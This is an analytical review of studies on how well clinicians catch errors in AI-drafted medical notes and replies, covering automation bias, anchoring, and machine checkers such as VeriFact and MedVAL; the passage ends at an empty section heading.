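To find out whether review helps, researchers need to judge the same text before and after review. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) did this in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, a study from before language models whose result is often repeated. They followed 217 notes that doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016, and compared each version with a careful transcript of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if the mistake could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

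| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 138 of 217 (63.6%) |
| After a professional transcriptionist edited it | 32 of 217 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor reviewed and signed it | 17 of 217 (7.8%) |

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence for human review. It does so in a passage on editing by clinicians and does not mention the transcriptionists, who accounted for most of the fall. The number of notes with a significant error fell by 121, and 106 of that reduction came before the doctors saw the text. The doctors then roughly halved the number that remained, which is worthwhile but a much weaker result than the headline figures suggest. The halving is also a net figure, since a doctor could have fixed one note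 and introduced an error into another.

The transcriptionists' task was to find errors that are easier to spot than a language model's. Speech recognition had produced phrases such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" (for "serial"), which almost any attentive reader would catch. A language model seldom writes anything so odd, so a reviewer of its drafts may do worse than the transcriptionists did.

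One of the clearest comparisons for language models comes from an emergency department in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) asked six physicians to write discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, the physicians edited drafts for the same cases in a new order. The drafts came from a small version of Llama 3 that the team had trained further on medical text and the hospital's own discharge cases. Three other emergency physicians rated the handwritten notes, untouched drafts and edited drafts without knowing which was which.

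A smaller trial in Kyoto, in February and March 2025, produced a very different result. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned ophthalmology doctors to write documents themselves or to edit drafts from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model. The 17 doctors who finished the trial each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six invented patients. The researchers kept a copy of each unedited draft.

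| Average rating | Written by a doctor | Untouched draft | Draft after a doctor edited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, completeness (out of 5) | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Seoul, correctness (out of 5) | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Seoul, conciseness (out of 5) | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Seoul, clinical usefulness (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |
| Kyoto, discharge summary overall (out of 10) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
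| Kyoto, referral letter overall (out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

In Seoul, editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and correct. These losses may not be real, because the raters saw each untouched draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, and could have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, only the difference in conciseness remained significant. In cases that had involved other specialists, the raters found the untouched drafts more useful.

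The edited notes also stayed close to the drafts, which physicians mostly trimmed rather than rewrote in their own words. For five of the six physicians, the edited note's wording was closer to the model's draft than to the note the same physician had written by hand earlier that day.

Song and colleagues also checked the 50 drafts for errors, and the results make a stronger case for review. They found one fabrication, in a draft that described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. This is direct evidence that reviewers can catch a fabrication, but six attempts at a single error are too few to estimate the detection rate, since they are compatible with anything from about 36% to over 99%. The physicians had also written up the same patient by hand shortly before, which should have made the invented splint easier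 to notice.

The benefit was much larger in Kyoto, where doctors' edits raised the average score by 1.8 points for summaries and 2.7 for referral letters. The edited drafts were rated better than documents other doctors had written without help. Editing a referral letter may have taken longer than writing one, although the difference was not statistically significant. The ratings need some caution because only one ophthalmologist scored each case, all five raters were among the study's authors, and two of them had created the test cases. The unedited drafts scored about as well as the doctors' own documents for possible harm, so much of the improvement was probably in general quality rather than safety.

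The two studies most likely differ because the Kyoto drafts were worse and gave doctors more to fix. In Kyoto, a small general model filled in fixed templates, and its drafts were worse than what doctors wrote themselves. The Seoul team had tuned its model to the department's own notes, and the drafts were already better than the physicians' on everything except conciseness.

Pooling the studies published so far settles little. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for peer-reviewed comparisons up to June 2025 and found only ten that qualified. Clinicians who worked with a model produced better documentation than clinicians who worked alone, but factual error rates were still about 26–36%. For accuracy in diagnosis and interpretation, only two studies could be combined. Clinicians with a model were right an estimated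 1.59 times as often, but the confidence interval, 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether the model helped or hurt. In studies that also tested the model alone, adding a clinician did not always improve the results.

### What is left to improve when the draft is good

*HealthBench* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, scores answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. As part of that work, physicians saw answers from OpenAI's models and tried to write better ones. They improved on the older models' answers but not on the newer models' answers.

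The g-AMIE test had a similar result. Physicians' edits made some diagnoses worse, and Vedadi and colleagues report that an independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in the appropriateness of diagnoses or treatment plans after editing. The pattern also appears in other fields. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all medical, that compared people, AI systems and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the task was to make a decision.

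Some doctors conclude from results like these that once AI is consistently better than physicians, human correction is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", as an August essay in JAMA put it (reported in Medical Economics, 2026). BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) also accepts that, on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can beat doctors who use it, but points out that such tests don't capture the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

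This could happen even if reviewers are as careful as ever, as the formula for the residual error rate shows. Suppose reviewers repair 60% of faulty drafts (d) and introduce errors into 1% of sound ones (f). Review then lowers the error rate only if more than about 1.6% of drafts are faulty.

| Faulty drafts before review | Faulty texts after review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 1.8% |
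| 1% | 1.4% |

The values of d and f are invented, and f in particular is almost never measured. But some models may already be near the threshold. GPT-5.1, for example, made consequential errors in at least 2.0% of its ward-round records in Zhu and colleagues' study. The same model can also be above the threshold on one task and below it on another.

Review may still be useful for safety despite the HealthBench and g-AMIE ratings, because both mainly measure the overall quality of the text, and a rare dangerous error hardly affects an average. In the Seoul study, physicians removed the invented splint from five of the 300 edited notes. If each removal raised a note's correctness by two points, these corrections alone would have raised the average by about 0.03. The average fell by 0.07. Anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that the physicians had made the notes slightly worse,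 and would miss their most important correction.

HealthBench's conversations also came without a real patient's record, so physicians had to improve answers using general medical knowledge, which newer models already have in abundance. A doctor who knows the patient or can open the chart has information that the model may lack. Many of the edits that Guo and colleagues describe, such as a correct dose or a detail of the patient's history, appear to rely on such information. As models improve, reviewers are likely to add less by polishing general answers and more by supplying or checking facts about the patient, though that advantage will also shrink if the model gets access to the full record.

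The errors that remain in good drafts may also be harder to find. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study of clinical summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which 2 of 100 summaries contained a fabrication and 25 left something out. Only one posed even a moderate risk of harm. O'Kane and colleagues note that omissions are especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Reviewers who mainly shorten drafts, as the eye surgeons did, are unlikely to add missing facts.

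Song and colleagues found omissions in six of their 50 drafts. The physicians' handwritten notes left out the same items 58% of the time, so many were probably minor. But the researchers did not report whether the physicians restored any of them when they edited the drafts.

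## How many errors reviewers miss, and why

Most studies that have tried to measure the detection rate, d, are simulations in which clinicians read AI output with known mistakes and researchers count how many the clinicians miss.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

The most direct test with replies to patients is *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, which Biro and colleagues published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician received 18 invented patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

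- One had a typing error in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One concerned a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and gave generic advice about stomach viruses.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. They did worst on the child with ketoacidosis, where only five flagged the problem. One physician corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the paper, reports that physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, so d is about one third. In this test, review would have reduced the share of faulty replies from 22% to about 15%, not counting any new errors the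 physicians introduced.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35–45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the text and still left the mistake in, though a software log would record them as active reviewers.

In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Despite the miss rates, these opinions had some basis, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious error. But trusting the drafts in general doesn't help a reviewer find the ones with serious errors. Physicians with calibrated trust would have trusted the reply about the sick child much less than the others.

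The study had no group that replied without AI, as Coconote's *AI in Patient Portal Messaging* (2025), a set of unsigned notes on the paper, points out. It is therefore unclear how many of the 20 would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. The physicians also lacked the patients' full records, but that probably made little difference, since these errors could mostly be caught using the message or general medical knowledge. Because the study used only four errors, the estimate of one third also depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

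Even so, with a d this low and a spoiling rate of 1%, review would lower the overall error rate only if more than about 2.9% of drafts were faulty. That threshold is 1.6% when reviewers repair 60% of the faulty drafts.

### Junior clinicians and trainees

A September 2026 study in the same journal produced an even lower figure. Junior clinicians in simulated encounters detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, according to Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a physician's newsletter. About 13% of the clinicians found none, and they were no better at finding errors when more was at stake. That last result counts against the hope that reviewers skim harmless drafts and save their attention for dangerous ones. The 15.8% is harder to interpret, because Ashoo doesn't say what counted as a hallucination. If minor slips counted, the detection rate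 for consequential errors could be higher.

*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) tested how well trainee general practitioners at four centres in China could spot faulty AI responses. GPT-4o first answered 386 questions from a Chinese examination in general medicine. Senior doctors found 87 responses faulty. Of these, 74 had the wrong answer and 13 had the right answer with a flawed explanation. The trainees then marked a selection of responses, half of them faulty, as correct, incorrect or uncertain. They worked in supervised groups so that they couldn't look anything up. The analysis covered 137 trainees, whose average age was 26. About half were unfamiliar with AI.

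The trainees' judgements were right 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The median trainee accepted 86% of the correct responses and 74% of the faulty ones. As reviewers, they would have a d of about 26% at best, because they would reject only about 26% of faulty drafts and might not repair all of those correctly. They would also reject about one in seven correct drafts, and rewriting those could introduce new errors.

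The trainees were least accurate on the clinical cases, which were also GPT-4o's weakest subject. The experts accepted only 44.2% of its responses there after checking its explanations. When reviewers and the model are weak on the same material, a test can give too high an estimate of d. Suppose half of a hospital's drafts are easy, with errors in 5% of them, and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. The other half are hard, with errors in 30%, and reviewers catch 20%. A test with equal numbers of easy and hard errors would put d at 40%, but in use it would be about 26%, because most of the errors would be in the hard drafts.

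### When the advice itself is wrong

A reviewer sometimes has to reject a draft's whole conclusion, as with the child who supposedly had a stomach virus. Trials of AI advice on diagnosis are relevant to such cases, but they don't test how people check a text, so they can't supply a value for d.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical references. One group could see the original, error-free recommendations, while the other could see a version in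 which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

Three doctors scored the physicians' answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in one group and 76.1% in the other.

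These averages cover all six cases, but only three had bad advice. If the planted errors didn't affect scores on the other three, they lowered physicians' scores by about 28 points on the cases with bad advice. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so not everyone saw the advice.

The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training did not make physicians immune to automation bias. Ashoo takes it as evidence that training makes no difference, but the trial can't show that because all 44 physicians had been trained, leaving no untrained group for comparison.

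In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information from any source has this effect. That is a fair objection to calling the result automation bias, because no group received the same wrong advice from a colleague or a textbook. The trial therefore can't show whether physicians defer to AI in particular or to any plausible suggestion. The distinction hardly matters for counting a hospital's errors, since the patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. If physicians tend to follow any confident suggestion, a warning about AI may do less than having them think the case through before they see the draft.

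The trial also had no group that worked without AI. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) included such a comparison in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations were not significantly better than no explanation.

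### Gains from right answers and losses from wrong ones

More experienced doctors can do much better. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. The AI system, CORA, searched guidelines and a textbook to answer multiple-choice questions, and cited the passages it used. Its answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a clinic could run on its own computers. For each of 16 questions, physicians first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their original choice.

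| Physician's first answer | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and physicians corrected almost five wrong answers for every correct one they changed to a wrong one. Some of the gain could have come simply from physicians looking at the question a second time, since the study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without CORA.

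Whether CORA's advice helps overall depends on how often CORA and the physicians are each wrong. Physicians switched to the right answer in 64.3% of the 171 decisions where CORA was right and they had started out wrong. They gave up the right answer in 35.4% of the 48 decisions where CORA was wrong and they had started out right. At those rates, the advice would do more harm than good only if decisions where just CORA was wrong were more than about 1.8 times as common as decisions where just the physician started out wrong. In this study, decisions where just the physician started out wrong were about 3.6 times as common.

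Seeing an AI's answers could make a very good specialist less accurate. Suppose a doctor is right 95% of the time, the AI is right 86% of the time (roughly CORA's level), and their mistakes are unrelated. If the doctor switched answers at the same rates as the physicians in the study, the doctor would change about 2.8% of answers from wrong to right and about 4.7% from right to wrong. A real specialist would probably be harder to sway. Still, a gain for the average physician doesn't guarantee a gain for the best one, whom a hospital may well choose as a reviewer.

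The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. When their first answer was right, they rejected nearly two thirds of CORA's wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues also argue from this that the physicians were not simply deferring to CORA. But someone who reviews a draft usually hasn't committed to an answer beforehand, and so has none to defend.

### Why errors get through

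AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, lists four psychological explanations for poor review, and Biro and colleagues suggest much the same ones. People monitor a reliable system less closely, have trouble thinking past an obvious solution, give less scrutiny to whatever matches their own suspicion, and rely too much on automation, especially when busy. These explanations are plausible and backed by a long history of research on automation. But counting missed errors doesn't show what caused them, and for AI-written text, the evidence is much better for some of these explanations than for others.

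**Fluent wording.** A model's wrong sentences read as smoothly as its right ones, so reviewers lose a cue that might have prompted them to check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, considers it plausible that fluent wording increases automation bias but found no study that had tested this directly. The nearest evidence is about citations. When CORA was wrong and the physician was initially right, physicians gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 decisions if they thought a cited passage supported CORA, compared with 2 of 25 if they saw no support.

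Physicians evidently had trouble distinguishing passages that backed a claim from those that were merely about the right disease and drug. But the numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians who found a passage convincing may also have been less sure of their answer to begin with.

*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* also predicts that better models will leave errors that are harder to recognise, but it is an opinion piece based on one small experiment.

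Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. They could not test this, since every physician saw the same four faulty drafts among the same 18. A proper test would compare reviewers who see many errors with reviewers who see few, and none of the studies described here did this.

Serious errors are likely to be much rarer in practice than in that simulation. If a physician reviews 20 drafts a day and 2% contain a consequential error, the physician encounters about two such errors in a working week and, with a d of one third, catches roughly one every week and a half. The physician seldom learns about the missed errors, so the drafts seem better than they are, and there is little reason to read the next one more carefully.

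Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that Biro and colleagues' physicians caught omissions about as often as outright errors. Omissions ought to be harder to catch, but with only four errors in total, the comparison is weak evidence. The physicians also had the patient's message beside the draft, so they could have noticed that the draft ignored the child's symptoms.

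Visit notes are a more typical test, and a harder one, because the missing item may exist only in a recording or in the doctor's memory. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-generated notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

**Anchoring on the draft.** A reviewer who reads "stomach virus" first starts from that answer and may adjust it too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives strong evidence that a suggestion can have this effect. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned standard risk categories to 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

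| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect was large even among the most experienced. But it involved mammogram categories, and nobody has shown that the wording of drafted advice sways reviewers as strongly. The eye surgeon let through hair-washing advice as "not completely wrong," which suggests that something similar happens with text.

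Time pressure may be one reason reviewers miss errors. AHRQ points out that hospitals introduce these tools to save effort, and clinicians may review less carefully to get that saving. The eye surgeons in *Editing with AI* spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, which leaves little time to question it. But Qazi and colleagues gave their physicians an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and bad advice still did plenty of damage, so time pressure can't be the whole explanation. Among the Chinese trainees, the faster ones applied stricter standards to GPT-4o's answers, though that may only mean that people who know a subject can spot mistakes quickly. No study here gave reviewers different amounts of time for the same drafts, which a proper test would require.

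**Errors outside the reviewer's knowledge.** A physician who hasn't read the current vaccination guidance can't tell that a draft is out of date, however carefully they read it. The evidence is better for this cause than for most of the others. Wrong suggestions had less effect on the more experienced radiologists, and the trainees did worst on difficult clinical cases. In Seoul, the only physician who left an invented splint in a discharge note was the least experienced of the six. The people compared also differed in other ways, but less experienced reviewers did worse in all three comparisons. This also suggests that assigning review to junior staff to save money will let more errors through.

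### How far the simulations carry over to practice

In the simulations, errors appeared in 4 of the 18 drafts given to primary care physicians, half of the responses given to trainees and half of the cases given to one of Qazi and colleagues' groups. These rates are clearly too high to be realistic for the most serious errors, since physicians at UC Davis rated about 5% of their AI-drafted notes as likely to cause harm, but they may be realistic if any error worth mentioning counts.

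Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two of the products described a physical examination in notes of telephone calls. The researchers used AI models to find and verify the failures. When they reviewed a sample of the notes again, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the verification was.

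Any measurement of d, the detection rate, also depends on what counts as an error. A trivial slip left in a note can be counted as a missed error or as a sensible use of the doctor's time. A detection rate therefore means little without a description of the errors. The four errors in Biro and colleagues' study were serious enough for the result to matter, but a physician could have recognised them without opening the chart. Detection may well be worse for a wrong dose that looks normal until someone compares it with the record.

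Reviewers may also be more careful in a study than at work because they know someone is watching. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital between January and March 2026. The 56 who regularly used AI, mostly ChatGPT, for clinical documents said they checked an average of 70% of its output line by line. Those who trusted the output more tended to check less of it, although the correlation was modest. Nearly two thirds had found an error that could have affected a patient.

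If reviewers catch a third of the errors in the documents they check and none in the rest, checking 70% of documents lowers d to about 23%. Skimming presumably catches some errors, so that figure may be slightly too low. But the 70% is self-reported, and few clinicians are likely to understate how carefully they check, so the true share may be lower.

Other differences favour real practice. A doctor who signs a visit note has met the patient, can open the record, and is responsible for what happens next. There may also be another chance to catch the mistake. A pharmacist may query a misspelt medicine, and the parents of a child who keeps getting worse will probably call again, though with ketoacidosis the delay could be dangerous.

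Familiarity with the case may be the biggest of these advantages. The physicians in Seoul had just written up the same patient by hand, and all but one removed the invented splint. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study knew each patient only from a message and caught about a third of the errors. One splint is too little evidence to be sure, but if familiarity explains much of the gap, a central team reviewing a hospital's drafts would probably miss more errors than the patient's own doctor would.

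## Ways to help reviewers catch more, including machine checkers

Chanda and colleagues had physicians answer each question before they saw the AI's answer. Reviewers could change the order of their work on drafts in a similar way, which is the simplest aid to try. Other aids point the reviewer to particular statements, and some first run the draft through a machine checker, a second AI system that looks for errors.

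### Forming a view before reading the draft

In August 2026, Xu and colleagues published a study in Nature Medicine in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. But people who saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgement deferred to it more. Physicians did too, especially when the AI's explanation came first. The account doesn't say how large the effect was.

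Another trial may appear to favour the opposite order. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis first. The other group wrote down their own answers, using ordinary references, before consulting the model. The system could also show both groups a comparison of the physician's and the model's diagnoses, with a critique of each.

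Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they consulted it second and 85% when they saw it first. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the trial was designed to detect a difference of about ten points. But the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

The two studies are compatible. GPT-4 scored 87% alone, and Everett and colleagues planted no errors in its analysis, so physicians who deferred to it usually did better. But reviewers have to catch the drafts that are wrong, and deferring to the AI on those drafts does harm.

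The trial also found a problem with asking the AI second. Physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, although the model had instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the physician went first, compared with 3% where the model did. The model was probably echoing the physician, which makes it less useful as a second opinion. A better design would have the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's.

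A physician could read the patient's message and note what the reply must do ("see this child today") before opening the drafted reply. Writing a full answer first would use up the time the draft saves, but a one-line note should take only seconds. The benefit is a guess based on studies of diagnosis, since neither trial tested drafted text. The note would probably help most when the reviewer doesn't know the patient, and less when a doctor reviews a visit note, having already formed a view during the visit.

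Telling reviewers that AI makes mistakes takes even less effort, but a general warning doesn't help them tell which drafts contain errors or where to look. Everett and colleagues reminded all their participants that the output could contain errors. Even so, among physicians who consulted the model second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases, although they rose in 52. One physician in the other group caught the model's mistake when it said the patient had a fever, pointing out that the case description did not mention one. The recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), just below the usual threshold.

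With a warning on that one statement, every physician would have known what to check. But a mistaken warning could lead a reviewer to delete correct advice, so the usefulness of specific warnings depends on how accurate the method that produces them is.

### Checking one claim at a time

The most thorough way to find such errors is to split the draft into single statements and look for the evidence behind each one. Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, measured how long this takes by hand. They used GPT-4o's advice to an invented 23-year-old patient who thought she might be pregnant and was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can seriously harm a fetus. Three pharmacists independently listed the claims in the reply, judged whether each was true, looked for contradictions and safety risks, searched for evidence, and considered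 what was missing. The reply contained 16 claims, and checking them took 18 minutes on average.

GPT-4o checked the same reply in 42 seconds and rated every claim true, but the reply contradicted itself. An early passage advised stopping isotretinoin after a positive pregnancy test, while the conclusion advised stopping immediately, which is what the pharmacists would have advised. GPT-4o also missed the contradiction when a separate prompt asked it to look for contradictions. In another part of the study, it had agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 isolated medical claims, so a checker can judge single claims well and still miss a dangerous conflict between two of them.

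For text about a particular patient, the evidence is mostly in the record. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a Stanford system that automates the search:

1. The software splits the draft into sentences or into smaller claims, such as "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease."
2. It splits the patient's notes in the same way and stores the resulting facts in a searchable database.
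3. For each statement in the draft, it retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best versions, with the date and type of the note they came from.
4. A language model compares the statement with those facts and labels it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed", with a reason.

In one example, an AI-written hospital summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason doctors had intubated a 77-year-old man. According to the nursing notes, they had intubated him for a procedure. VeriFact labelled the statement "Not Supported" and showed the relevant notes. It marked 27 of the other 29 claims as supported, so a reviewer who trusted those labels would have had only three claims left to check.

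To test the system, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from human-written and AI-written summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Three clinicians judged each statement, which took 1,618 hours in all, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that rate, one clinician would need more than an hour to check a summary with 30 statements.

On the AI-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, but the comparison is uneven because a majority vote cancels out many individual errors, which makes it easier to agree with than another clinician.

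Most of the agreement also came from statements that were plainly supported. When at least one clinician had called a statement in an AI-written summary unsupported, the clinicians agreed with one another only about a third of the time, roughly the rate expected if one clinician usually objected and the other two did not. The high overall figure is therefore weak evidence that clinicians agree on the statements that matter most to a reviewer.

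VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, so if an old note contains a mistaken diagnosis, the software can use it as support for the same mistake in the draft. It also does not look for omissions. Finding them would mean checking whether each fact in the record appears in the draft, as doctors did by hand with consultation transcripts in the study by Asgari and colleagues. That is harder to automate for a summary, because a good summary leaves out most of the record and the software would have to identify which facts matter.

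The system also did worse on summaries written by doctors, who drew on conversations and notes missing from the database. When the researchers classed claims only as supported or not supported, agreement was 79.2%. Chung and colleagues expect a similar problem when a clinician edits an AI draft and adds facts from memory, so running the check before editing makes sense. A second run afterwards might catch errors the reviewer introduced, but it would also flag correct details that only the reviewer knew.

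General health advice needs a different kind of evidence, usually a study or guideline. The cited source may not exist, may not contain the claim, or may contain the claim without justifying the advice that the draft bases on it. For example, a draft might cite a real study in which a drug helped people with severe, treatment-resistant depression, report the result correctly, and then recommend the drug for depression in general. Checking that the study exists and contains the claim would not catch this error. Someone would also have to consider which patients the study covered.

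A database search can settle whether a source exists, but a language model working from memory is less reliable. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI graders often flagged real evidence as fabricated, particularly studies published after the grader's training data ended. Systems like VeriFact are well suited to checking whether a passage contains the claim, because that means comparing two texts. Experts' time is best spent on whether the conclusion follows and whether it applies to the particular patient, because those questions need clinical judgement.

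### How MedVAL grades a draft

Some machine checkers grade the whole text for risk. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) presents one of these, MedVAL, which was developed at Stanford. MedVAL compares a text with its source, such as a radiology report that a model has rewritten for a patient or a consultation that it has summarised. It lists the errors it finds and gives the text one of four risk grades.

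| Grade | Meaning | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No risk | Expert review not required |
| 2 | Low risk | Expert review optional |
| 3 | Moderate risk | Expert review required |
| 4 | High risk | Expert rewrite required |

MedVAL is a way of training a model to do this without physicians' labels. One model, the generator, produces a clean text and a version with a requested level of error, δ, which is 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Another, the validator, estimates the level of error in each. If *a* is the estimate for the clean text and *b* the estimate for the altered one, the training score is:

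score = 1 − [a² + (b − δ)² + (b − a − δ)²] / 6

The first two terms in the brackets penalise wrong estimates for each text, and the third penalises a wrong estimate of the difference between them. The researchers kept only pairs that scored at least 0.9. If the validator rates the clean text correctly but misjudges the altered one by one level, the score is about 0.96 and the pair is kept. An error of two levels lowers the score to about 0.85, so the pair is discarded. The researchers used GPT-4o for both roles, and 1,131 of 2,000 examples passed. They then trained other models, including a small one that a hospital could run on its own computers, to reproduce the assessments.

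Twelve physicians graded 840 texts to test the result. One text was an AI summary of a radiology report. The report stated that nothing suggested pneumonia, but the summary included "Suggestive of pneumonia" and put calcium deposits in the wrong blood vessel. A physician graded the summary high risk. GPT-4o graded it low risk before MedVAL training but identified both errors afterwards.

The table counts grades 3 and 4 as unsafe. Its last two columns show what the published rates would give for 1,000 drafts if 5% were unsafe, which is close to the share of visit notes that UC Davis physicians rated as likely to cause harm.

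| Checker | Unsafe texts flagged | Safe texts passed | Flags per 1,000 drafts | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 83.5% | 86.1% | 174 | 24% |
| GPT-4o with MedVAL training | 79.2% | 90.6% | 129 | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 85.8% | 64.3% | 382 | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B with MedVAL training | 83.9% | 75.2% | 278 | 15% |

Training mostly reduced false alarms, and it made both models slightly worse at finding unsafe texts. The decline is easy to miss because Aali and colleagues' headline results combine the two measures. The proportions in the last column are low because most drafts in this calculation are sound, whereas more than half of the test texts were unsafe. With the small trained model, a reviewer would open about seven flagged drafts for each one with a serious error. That could still be worthwhile if the reviewer would otherwise have to read 20.

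Aali and colleagues also report that GPT-4o was statistically no worse than a single physician at matching the majority view of several physicians, within a margin they considered clinically negligible. The single physician's own grade counted towards that majority, which slightly favoured the physician. But the comparison covered only 90 texts, 15 from each task, and it tested grading rather than reviewing drafts during a working day.

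Most of the unsafe texts came from prompts that asked for errors, although the models also made unprompted mistakes. On MEDEC, a separate benchmark of errors in medical text, GPT-4o with MedVAL training was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% on the researchers' own safe-or-unsafe test. The gap suggests that a hospital should not expect the published rates to hold for its own notes, though it is not an exact measure of lost accuracy because the tasks differ.

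### Where machine checkers fail

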